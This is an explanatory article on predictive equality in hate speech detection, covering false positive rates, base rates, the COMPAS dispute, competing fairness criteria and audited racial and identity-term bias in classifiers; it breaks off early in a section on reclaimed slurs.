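# Predictive equality in hate speech detection, and when unequal false positive rates can be justified

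## Hate classifiers and their errors

A hate classifier is a program that sorts posts or user accounts into hateful and not hateful. Social media companies, newspapers with comment sections and forum operators use these programs because people write far more than any staff could read. Definitions of hate differ between platforms. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a typical one, telling annotators to call a text hateful if it promotes violence against a person or group, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender. Under that definition, swearing and ordinary insults are offensive but not hateful, and a good classifier should label them as not hateful.

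Every classifier makes mistakes, and those mistakes can affect some groups more than others. Predictive equality requires that people who have written nothing hateful face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever group they belong to. Disputes about it often depend on what someone has counted and out of what total.

### From text to flag

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe a recent design from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The system combines an instruction, the written policy and the content to judge into one prompt. The sample prompt also has slots for the account's name, self-description, country, follower count and recent posts. A language model works through the policy step by step and gives a verdict. The system then takes the probability the model assigns to "violation"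 as a score, and flags the content if the score is at or above a threshold.

Older classifiers do the same task with less information. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, takes a short text on its own and scores it from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", a wider notion than hate that includes rude and disrespectful comments. A comment that scores 0.62 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 0.5 for Google's ShieldGemma model and 0.7 for Perspective. A higher threshold produces fewer wrongful flags but misses more hate, so the choice depends on which mistake the platform considers worse.

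A Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70 percent chance of being toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, and no real comment section has that mix. Even if 0.7 did mean 70 percent on that data set, it would mean only about 2 percent in a stream where one comment in a hundred is toxic. Language models that reason before they answer produce scores that bunch near 0 and 1, because the written reasoning has usually settled the verdict already. Moving the threshold between those extremes therefore changes few verdicts. Liu and colleagues get smoother scores by running the model several times on the same post and averaging the results.

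### The four outcomes

Each post is either hateful or not, and the classifier either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are an invented example of a classifier's results on 10,000 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | 70 true positives (TP) | 30 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| **Not hateful** | 198 false positives (FP) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
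| **Total** | 268 | 9,732 | 10,000 |

Three quantities follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all posts that is hateful: 100 / 10,000, or 1 percent.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 198 / 9,900, or 2 percent.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of hateful posts that it misses: FN / (FN + TP) = 30 / 100, or 30 percent.

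A classifier with an FPR of 2 percent can still be wrong in most of its flags. Here, 198 of the 268 flags are wrong, so precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 26 percent. There are 99 harmless posts for every hateful one, so flagging even 2 percent of the harmless posts produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

Real base rates are about this low. Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, with 1.7 percent in India and 0.2 percent in Kenya. If the classifier in the table kept its FPR of 2 percent and its FNR of 30 percent in both countries, its precision would be about 38 percent in India and 7 percent in Kenya, solely because hateful tweets are rarer in Kenya.

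Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. This does not mean that Facebook removes 9 percent of harmless posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) use a different denominator, stating that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in a quarter. Since nearly all content is harmless, that second figure is close to a false positive rate (in the table, 198 out of 10,000 is 1.98 percent, against an FPR of 2 percent). But both figures are worldwide averages over every kind of violation, including nudity and scams. For hate in particular, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has headings for prevalence, content actioned, appeals and restored posts. Restored posts are a poor measure of false positives, because they include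 only the mistakes that somebody caught.

Calculating any of these quantities also assumes that the human labels are correct. In *HateDay* the three annotators agreed on 93.4 percent of tweets, and a majority vote settled nearly all the rest. A "false positive" is strictly a disagreement between the classifier and the annotators, so if the annotators misjudge one group's speech, the error will not show up in the measured false positive rate.

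Tonneau and colleagues looked for false positives among the tweets that the best models available to them in 2024 scored highest. Of the top fifty tweets in each language or country, about a third on average were offensive but not hateful. Many of the neutral ones mentioned somebody else's hate speech, for instance to ask who had said it. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation.

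### What each error costs

A false positive harms the speaker first, and how much depends on what the platform does with a flag. The harm can be slight, as when administrators of Discourse forums set Perspective thresholds for warning a user before posting or for sending a submitted post to a moderator. Large platforms go further and remove the post, show it to fewer people, or disable the account. Reduced reach is perhaps the hardest to contest, since the writer may never notice it. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that critics inside Meta complained that its language models had blocked harmless content or made it invisible, a criticism Meta rejects.

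An appeal can undo some of this damage. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that staff told the Guardian users now have a harder time getting wrongly removed posts back.

AI developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from the data on which they train language models. This also removes harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand the affected communities less well.

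A false negative leaves an attack online, where it harms the people it targets. Hartmann and colleagues list the silencing of marginalised people, worse mental health and violence among the effects of online abuse. Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021) note in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* that researchers have also linked online hate to youth suicides, mass shootings and extremist recruitment. These are the combined effects of many posts, though, and nobody can say how much a single missed post contributes. A wrongful suspension has one identifiable victim, so the two errors are hard to weigh against each other even before considering how they affect different groups.

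### Posts and users

A classifier can judge a single post or a whole account. Platforms have moved some of their effort towards accounts because a few people write much of the hate. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2017 study by the think tank Demos in which 6 percent of users had sent half of the Islamophobic tweets collected. From 2017 on, Twitter increasingly suspended entire accounts instead of taking down individual tweets. Ahmed and colleagues built classifiers to judge accounts. Their data included up to 200 tweets per user and a record of who had retweeted whom.

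A classifier's inputs are separate from what it classifies. Meta's sample prompt includes the account's recent posts and follower count as background to the content under review. A user classifier draws on similar material but classifies the person, so a false positive can lead to them losing their whole account, rather than the one post they would lose with a post classifier.

The false positive rate over posts can't be converted directly into the rate over users either. Take the post classifier from the table, with its FPR of 2 percent, and a user who writes 100 harmless posts. If the mistakes were independent, that user would have an 87 percent chance of at least one wrongful flag. A platform that suspended people after a single flag would therefore suspend most harmless users who post that often, which is why a user classifier has to weigh the whole record. In practice the mistakes are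 unlikely to be independent. Someone whose ordinary vocabulary triggers false positives will be flagged repeatedly, while someone else is never flagged. A rate over posts also gives more weight to people who post more, whereas a rate over users counts each person once.

### The group that writes and the group that is mentioned

To compare error rates across groups, researchers must first decide which posts belong to which group. They can sort posts by author group, the group the writer belongs to, or by mentioned group, the group the post is about. Ahmed and colleagues sorted by author group when they compared false positive rates for 136 African-American users with those for 4,836 other users. Other errors depend on the mentioned group. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic purely because it names an identity. To measure this fault, a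 researcher has to collect harmless posts about gay people, whether or not gay people wrote them.

A post by one author may be about several groups. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, give the example of a harmless comment that women and non-white people face disadvantages in hiring. In their data, the comment counts as a post about six racial and ethnic groups, including Asian, Black and Latinx people, so wrongly flagging it would raise the false positive rate for all six.

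Sorting posts by author and sorting them by subject can give different results for the same classifier. Suppose it flags 10 percent of harmless posts that mention gay people and 1 percent of all other harmless posts. If gay users mention gay people in 20 percent of their harmless posts, and straight users in 2 percent, the FPR is 2.8 percent for gay authors and about 1.2 percent for straight ones. If both groups mentioned gay people equally often, their FPRs would be equal. A platform could then accurately report equal false positive rates across author groups, even though its classifier was still ten times as likely to flag a harmless post if it mentioned gay people.

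The effect of false negatives depends even more on whether a group writes the posts or is their subject. When a classifier misses more of the hateful posts *by* members of a group, those members escape moderation more often, but when it misses more of the hateful posts *about* a group, that group gets less protection. Gupta and colleagues treat gaps in protection as a possible question of distributive justice. Both authorship and subject matter are relevant to reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostile meaning. The slur refers to the targeted group, and whether the post is hateful depends largely on whether its author belongs to that group.

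### Moderation in late 2026

Perspective was the usual tool for scoring comments, and for research on them, for most of a decade. It launched in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media. It closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

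Language models that read a written policy are replacing classifiers trained on labeled examples. To build such a classifier, according to *Case as Judge* (2026), a company turned its policy into guidelines for annotators, paid them to label thousands of examples and trained the classifier on the labels. A change of policy could mean starting over with new labels. Now a company can put the policy directly in the prompt and change a rule by editing the text. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely downloadable model that takes any written policy and returns a label with an explanation. According to a Financial Times report relayed by heise online, Meta's models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and the company wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types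 of content by the end of the year.

Meta says that in its latest tests these systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. That may well be right on average, but the systems could still make more mistakes about one group and fewer about everybody else, and Meta's statement gives no breakdown. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the change when Meta announced it in March but warned of bias and of trouble with sarcasm and coded language. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks outside experts, among other things, how to test and audit such systems.

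The table of four outcomes applies to a language model as it did to Perspective, but a measurement now remains valid for less time. Small changes in the wording of a policy can reverse the decision on the same post, so a false positive rate holds only for a particular model with a particular prompt. Perspective already had a version of this problem because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions, and Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompts no more carefully.

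## What predictive equality requires

A classifier satisfies predictive equality for two groups, A and B, when

P(flag | not hateful, group A) = P(flag | not hateful, group B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each side of the equation is one group's false positive rate. If the classifier flags 190 of group A's 9,500 harmless posts and 180 of group B's 9,000, both rates are 2 percent and the criterion holds.

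A and B can be groups of authors or groups mentioned in posts, and the formula works for user accounts as well as for posts. For example, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compares mentioned groups and reports that the Chinese language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group.

### The COMPAS dispute

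The term comes from research on criminal courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. They found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, because ProPublica compared defendants who had not reoffended, while Northpointe compared defendants rated high risk.

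Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the name "predictive equality" for the condition that COMPAS had failed. In their version, among defendants who would not commit a violent crime if released, courts must detain the same share of each racial group. They cite earlier work for the idea. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defined "error rate balance" as equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive equality requires only the first. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, list that requirement separately as "false positive error rate balance", and Ahmed and colleagues treat this name and "predictive equality" as synonyms in their study of hateful users.

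### Other criteria with similar names

Several other fairness criteria use the same four outcomes, and their names are easy to mix up. Suppose a classifier judges 10,000 posts from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged (TP) | 400 | 800 |
| Non-hateful posts | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Non-hateful posts flagged (FP) | 100 | 200 |

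The next table applies the main criteria to these numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, or 1 − FNR. Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive equality | Share of non-hateful posts flagged (FPR) | 1.1% | 2.2% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of hateful posts flagged (TPR) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
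| Equalized odds | FPR and TPR | 1.1%, 80% | 2.2%, 80% | No |
| Demographic parity | Share of all posts flagged | 5% | 10% | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 80% | 80% | Yes |

The table omits calibration because it concerns the scores behind the flags. Calibration requires that posts with a given score be equally likely to be hateful in every group. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular threshold, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that some writers use the two names interchangeably. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and, in both groups, a post scoring 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being hateful and a post scoring 0.6 has a 60 percent chance. If most of group A's flagged posts score 0.9 and most of group B's score 0.6, a larger share of group A's flags will be correct.

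Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal flag rates across groups, regardless of whether the posts are hateful. Ahmed and colleagues rejected it for that reason. A classifier could meet this requirement while classifying white supremacists as normal users. It might also have to flag more African-American users, who are usually the victims of hate, just to match the rate for other users.

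"Equal opportunity" causes the most confusion, because some papers on hate speech use it for false positives. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) says that a gap in false positive rates violates "Equality of Opportunity", and cites the 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro that introduced the criterion. But Hardt, Price and Srebro required equal true positive rates. They had in mind decisions where the positive outcome is something people want, such as a loan or a job, and where the person wronged is a qualified applicant whom the system turns down. In moderation, people want their posts to stay up. If we relabel "not hateful" as the positive class, equal opportunity means that harmless posts from every group must be equally likely to stay up, which is predictive equality. The 2020 paper's usage is therefore defensible, but a reader who takes the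 term in its usual sense will think the paper measured missed hate. *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) makes a similar point about parole, observing that the label fits better when the positive condition is beneficial.

### How base rates affect false positive rates

In the example above, the classifier is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of hate from each. Group B's harmless posts are still about twice as likely as group A's to be flagged, because the base rate of hate speech is 10 percent in group B and 5 percent in group A.

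To see why, count a group's false positives starting from its hateful posts. The classifier catches a share of them equal to TPR. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones; at a precision of 0.8, that means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Finally, divide by the number of non-hateful posts. If p is the base rate, the group has p / (1 − p) hateful posts for each non-hateful one, and so

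FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This is Chouldechova's equation, which she writes with 1 − FNR in place of TPR. It also follows from Bayes' rule. The appendix to *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) uses f, the share of the group's cases that the classifier marks as positive, to write TPR = PPV × f / p and FPR = (1 − PPV) × f / (1 − p). Dividing FPR by TPR cancels f and gives the equation above.

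With the numbers from the example:

- Group A: 1/19 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 1.1 percent
- Group B: 1/9 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 2.2 percent

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any classifier, from a keyword filter to a language model. When base rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, which is why the earlier comparison of India and Kenya had equal error rates but unequal precision.

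A platform that wants equal false positive rates in the example therefore has to give something up. It could lower group B's rate to group A's 1.1 percent and still catch 80 percent of group B's hateful posts, but only with a better classifier for that group, one that raises precision to 89 percent. If precision stayed at 80 percent, the classifier could catch only 38 percent of those posts. Raising the threshold for group B would probably give a result between these two, with higher precision and more missed hate. Alternatively, the platform could let group A's rate rise to 2.2 percent, which would lower precision for group A to about 65 percent without catching any more hate.

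COMPAS had the same problem. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, and with equal precision and equal catch rates, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also caught a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

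Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in 2016. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarise it, no algorithm can meet three conditions except in degenerate cases, which in practice means equal base rates or perfect prediction. The scores must be calibrated, people who would commit a crime must have the same average score in every group, and so must people who would not. The last condition, "balance for the negative class", resembles predictive equality but differs because the average score does not determine how many people are above the threshold. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give an example with six women and six men applying for a job. The unsuitable women score 5.3 on average and the unsuitable men 2.8. Yet at a threshold of 5, one in three unsuitable applicants of each sex gets through,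 so the false positive rates are equal.

Neither theorem makes predictive equality unattainable. Equal false positive rates are compatible with equal precision if the classifier catches different shares of hate, and with calibrated scores if each group has its own threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that separate thresholds are the best way to satisfy the criterion. They assume that every detention does the same amount of harm, measured in crimes prevented. With no fairness condition, the best rule is to detain everyone whose probability of committing a violent crime is above that amount. If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule still detains the riskiest people first, but with a different cut-off for each group. A moderator following such a rule might flag posts by group A when they are 50 percent likely to be hateful and posts by group B only at 60 percent. A post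 with a 55 percent chance of being hateful would then be flagged if someone in group A wrote it, but not if someone in group B did. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) goes further and uses the effect of base rates to argue that unequal false positive rates are no sign of unfairness.

Ahmed and colleagues think it plausible that base rates of hate speech do not differ by race, because nothing suggests that people of one race are intrinsically more hateful than people of another. If so, the conflict disappears when authors are grouped by race, at least in principle. It probably remains when posts are grouped by whom they mention, since some groups attract far more abuse than others. The base rate in any data set also depends on how researchers collected and labelled it. Xia and colleagues looked at tweets that a dialect model identified as African American English (AAE), a dialect used by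 many Black Americans. In one widely used collection, annotators had marked 97 percent of these tweets as hateful or offensive. The figure was 71 percent in another collection, and neither number is a reliable estimate of how often Black Americans post abuse.

### Why hate researchers choose this criterion

The usual argument is that a flag is a penalty, and fairness in penalties is mainly about who suffers them undeservedly. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) built this idea into *Aequitas*, an auditing toolkit for public agencies. Under its "fairness tree", which they designed with policymakers, an auditor should compare false positives across groups if a decision will hurt people. If it will help them, the auditor should compare false negatives, because the person wronged is the one who needed help and did not get it.

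Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for an American city that wanted to find the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000, and offer them preventive help. The model predicted nearly the same thing as COMPAS. But a person wrongly put on the list would only receive help they did not need, so the audit set false positives aside and compared how often the model had overlooked people in each group. False positives are more harmful when a judge uses a similar prediction to keep people in jail, because those wrongly flagged lose their freedom.

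Chouldechova derived how unequal false positive rates produce unequal penalties. Suppose a rule gives everyone rated high risk a harsh penalty and everyone else a lenient one. Among people who did nothing wrong, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference between the harsh and lenient penalties, multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. For example, if a platform suspends flagged users for a week, and the false positive rates over users are 1.1 percent for group A and 2.2 percent for group B, harmless members of group A would lose about 1.8 hours each on average, and harmless members of group B about 3.7 hours. These averages are small only because few harmless users are suspended, and each of those suspended loses a full week. If the suspension lasted a year, the gap would be 52 times as large.

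Ahmed and colleagues add two reasons specific to hate speech. Hate classifiers have historically wrongly flagged minority groups more often than others. They also consider a false positive worse than a false negative, because it punishes the very people the classifier is supposed to protect. The first is a good reason to measure false positives. The second is harder to establish, because a false negative can also hurt those people.

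Leben raises a version of this objection to the Aequitas rule. He reads the rule as a principle of not making people worse off, and doubts that anyone can apply it cleanly once they count everyone a decision affects. Mistakenly releasing a dangerous prisoner doesn't harm the prisoner but may well harm the public. Likewise, a flag on a hateful post penalises its author and protects its target. The case for predictive equality is therefore strongest when the groups are author groups and a flag substantially harms the author, and weaker for mentioned groups. When a classifier wrongly removes a harmless post about Muslims, the author might not be Muslim, and the harm to Muslims is more diffuse because it consists in people being less free to discuss them.

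### What the criterion leaves out

The formula for predictive equality doesn't include false negatives, and Makhlouf and colleagues call the criterion "completely insensitive" to them. A classifier that never flags anything satisfies it, because its false positive rate is zero for every group. A classifier that flags every post also satisfies it, because the rate is always 100 percent. More realistically, a classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless posts about Christians and 2 percent of those about Muslims satisfies predictive equality even if it misses 20 percent of the attacks on Christians and 70 percent of those on Muslims.

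*Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested language models on sentences that differed only in the group they named. With the rest of the wording held constant, much of the gap in false positives disappeared, but the gaps in false negatives remained. An audit limited to false positives would have missed this more persistent problem. Equalized odds covers both kinds of error, but an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when base rates differ.

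The formula also sets no limit on how high the rates can be. A platform with rates of 1 and 3 percent can satisfy it by raising the lower rate to 3 percent, which makes one group worse off and helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They demonstrate it on a standard census data set using the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR. As they forced the gap between the groups to shrink, the true negative rate of the better-off group tended to fall, although the curve was noisy. They propose instead to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For hate detection, that would mean a ceiling on each group's false positive rate, such as 1 percent. Raising one group's rate can't help a platform meet a ceiling, unless the change is needed to bring another group under it.

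### Equal, or no higher

There is also a weaker version of predictive equality. The strict version requires the protected group's false positive rate to equal everyone else's. The one-sided reading requires only that it be no higher. They give the same answer in every case except one:

| Protected group's FPR | Everyone else's FPR | Strict equality | One-sided reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | Violated | Violated |
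| 2% | 2% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 1% | 2% | Violated | Satisfied |

People argue about the case in the last row when they consider giving a historically harmed group extra protection from wrongful flags. The one-sided reading already permits a lower false positive rate for that group, so there is nothing to justify. On the strict reading, the lower rate is a violation, and anyone who wants to keep it has to explain why some other consideration outweighs equality.

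Ahmed and colleagues have stated both versions. In their 2021 preprint, they say the false positive rate for African-Americans should be "no higher than that for all other users". They leave this sentence out of the version published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2022, where they say that from a purely technical point of view the two rates should be "close to, if not exactly, equal", and acknowledge that a much lower rate for African-Americans is a problem from that viewpoint. Their best classifier produced such a gap. It met the preprint's standard but needed a moral defence under the published standard, and they sketch one.

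The one-sided reading would accept a classifier that wrongly flags none of the protected group's harmless posts and 20 percent of everyone else's. Leben criticizes the Aequitas rule for a similar weakness, since it allows arbitrarily large gaps in whichever error it does not cover. A ceiling like the one Mittelstadt and colleagues propose would deal with the worst cases. The one-sided reading also requires someone to decide which groups to protect. If every group's rate must be no higher than the rate for everyone else, the reading becomes strict equality, because the group with the highest rate can comply only when all the rates are equal.

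Auditing tools also have to use one of the two readings. Saleiro and colleagues divide each group's false positive rate by that of a reference group and accept any ratio between a limit, such as 0.8, and its inverse, 1.25. A protected group therefore fails the test if its rate is far below or far above the reference group's. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), in an example using COMPAS, instead flags a group only if its false positive rate is more than five percentage points above the overall rate, so groups with unusually low rates are not flagged.

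The choice between a ratio and a difference matters too, because false positive rates for hate speech are often low. Rates of 1.1 and 2.2 percent are only about one point apart, well within a five-point margin, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the 0.8 test. Some margin is necessary because two measured rates will almost never match exactly. In the data set where annotators had marked 97 percent of the AAE tweets as abusive, Xia and colleagues had only 49 non-abusive AAE tweets in the test set, so one more false positive would have raised the rate by two points.

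Auditors have good reason to divide groups more finely, although doing so makes small samples a bigger problem. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), warns that equal overall rates for Black and white defendants can conceal unequal rates among defendants with similar criminal records. A hate classifier could likewise have equal rates for Black and white users overall but wrongly flag young Black users more often than young white users. But an auditor who checks hundreds of subgroups will find some gaps by chance, so the method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* also limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags.

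## Why some groups are wrongly flagged more often

Most of the hate speech classifiers that researchers have audited learned from posts that people labelled by hand. Such a classifier learns which words and phrasings tend to go with the label "hateful" or "toxic", including some that go with it only by accident. If one group's harmless posts contain more of those words, that group gets more false positives, even though the classifier has no information about anyone's group.

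### Identity words

An early and much-cited case came from Jigsaw itself. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, explained why a toxicity model gave a high score to "I am a gay man". It had learned from 127,820 comments that Wikipedia editors had written on the site's discussion pages, each of which raters had marked as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. In their test set, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

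0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58 percent

A model trained on few harmless uses of a word will treat the word as evidence of abuse. "Heterosexual" didn't cause this problem, because it was slightly less common in toxic comments than in comments overall.

To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, half of them toxic and half harmless, and filled them with 51 identity words to get 77,000 test sentences. They calculated a false positive rate for each word and added up how far these rates were from the overall rate, which gave a total of 74.13. A single model can't score above 51 with 51 words, so the total presumably covers all ten copies of the model that they trained. If so, a word's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

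Adding 4,620 harmless passages that contained the affected words reduced the total to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages left it at 77.72. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples caused part of the problem, although most of the gap remained.

These false positive rates are for comments that mention a group. Dixon and colleagues had no information about who wrote the Wikipedia comments, so they could not measure the effect on gay authors.

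### African American English

A harmless post can also be wrongly flagged because of its dialect, even if it doesn't name any group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave Perspective two sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 percent, although speakers of African American English (AAE) understand the second as harmless.

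Sap and colleagues suspected that the disparity started with the annotators. They took two collections of tweets often used to train classifiers, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by paid online workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model, which had been trained on census data and the locations of 60 million tweets to identify words typical of Black and of white neighbourhoods. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely the workers were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

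They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its labels with the workers' labels. The table shows the share of tweets that wrongly received each label. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose wording is typical of white neighbourhoods.

| Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Hate speech" (smaller collection) | 0.8% | 3.8% |
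| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| "Hateful" (larger collection) | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are for offensive and abusive language, which most platforms don't define as hate. For hate speech itself, the gap is small in one collection, and in the other, white-aligned tweets are wrongly flagged more often. So a platform that had used the first classifier to remove only hate speech would have wrongly removed more white-aligned tweets than AAE tweets. People often mistake the 46 percent figure for a false positive rate for hate speech. The figure is also imprecise, because the workers left so few AAE tweets unmarked. Xia and colleagues got 38 percent when they trained the same type of model on the same collection.

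False negatives also favored white-aligned authors. In the smaller collection, the classifier failed to flag 7.9 percent of the white-aligned tweets that workers had marked as offensive or hateful, but only 1.1 percent of the AAE tweets marked that way.

Sap and colleagues tested whether knowing more about the speaker would change the labels by having new workers judge 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was told that the author was probably Black. Workers who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. This fell to 33.1 percent among those who saw the dialect and 30.1 percent among those told the author's likely race. Workers told the likely race were also offended themselves less often, in 18.0 percent of judgements compared with 26.9 percent for those who saw only the text.

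The experiment's extra instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless when Black people use them, so some of the drop may just be workers following those instructions. Still, the labels clearly depended on information that the original workers did not have, and for words that AAE speakers themselves find harmless, the informed label is better.

### One word used at different rates

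Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five collections of tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote in Black-aligned language and 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote in white-aligned language. The classifiers applied nine of their eleven negative labels, which included "racism" and "harassment", significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. For example, the classifier trained on the smaller of the two collections Sap and colleagues used labeled 4.9 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 1.9 percent of white-aligned ones as hate speech.

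Nobody had labelled these millions of tweets for hate, so the percentages are flag rates, not false positive rates. They show a violation of demographic parity, which could in principle reflect a real difference in what people wrote. Davidson and colleagues doubted this because they expected white users, if anything, to post more racist language, but they could not rule it out.

Their second experiment looked only at tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", the form that many AAE speakers use casually. The classifier trained on the larger of Sap's two collections called 91.2 percent of the Black-aligned tweets with this word hateful, and 93.0 percent of the white-aligned ones. It therefore treated the word almost identically whoever used it. But the word appeared in about 2.25 percent of all Black-aligned tweets and only 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones. Multiplying these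 out:

- Black-aligned: 2.25% × 0.912 = 2.1 percent of all tweets
- White-aligned: 0.15% × 0.930 = 0.1 percent of all tweets

Over all tweets, this classifier labeled 11.1 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 6.1 percent of white-aligned tweets hateful. One word thus accounts for nearly two of the five percentage points between them. A classifier can apply the same rule to everyone and still flag one group far more often if the rule depends on a word that group uses more.

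Other features of the dialect must also have made the classifier more likely to call a tweet hateful. Among tweets containing the b-word, it called 7.4 percent of the Black-aligned ones hateful, compared with 2.7 percent of the white-aligned ones.

Davidson and colleagues also pointed to how researchers had collected the tweets. Two of the five teams searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate terms. Some of those words are common in AAE, so at least one of the collections contained far too much AAE, most of which annotators marked as offensive. Feminist and anti-racism activists served as expert annotators for one of the collections, but the classifier trained on it still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

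Both of these 2019 studies mostly use dialect as a proxy for the author's race, but many Black Americans don't write in AAE, and some people who do are not Black. Sap and colleagues also had one set of tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. In that set, their classifier labelled tweets by African-American authors offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors, compared with more than twice as often when they sorted tweets by dialect.

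### Reclaimed slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by collecting 300 posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. For each word, six to nine members of the community it targets said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author was an outsider.

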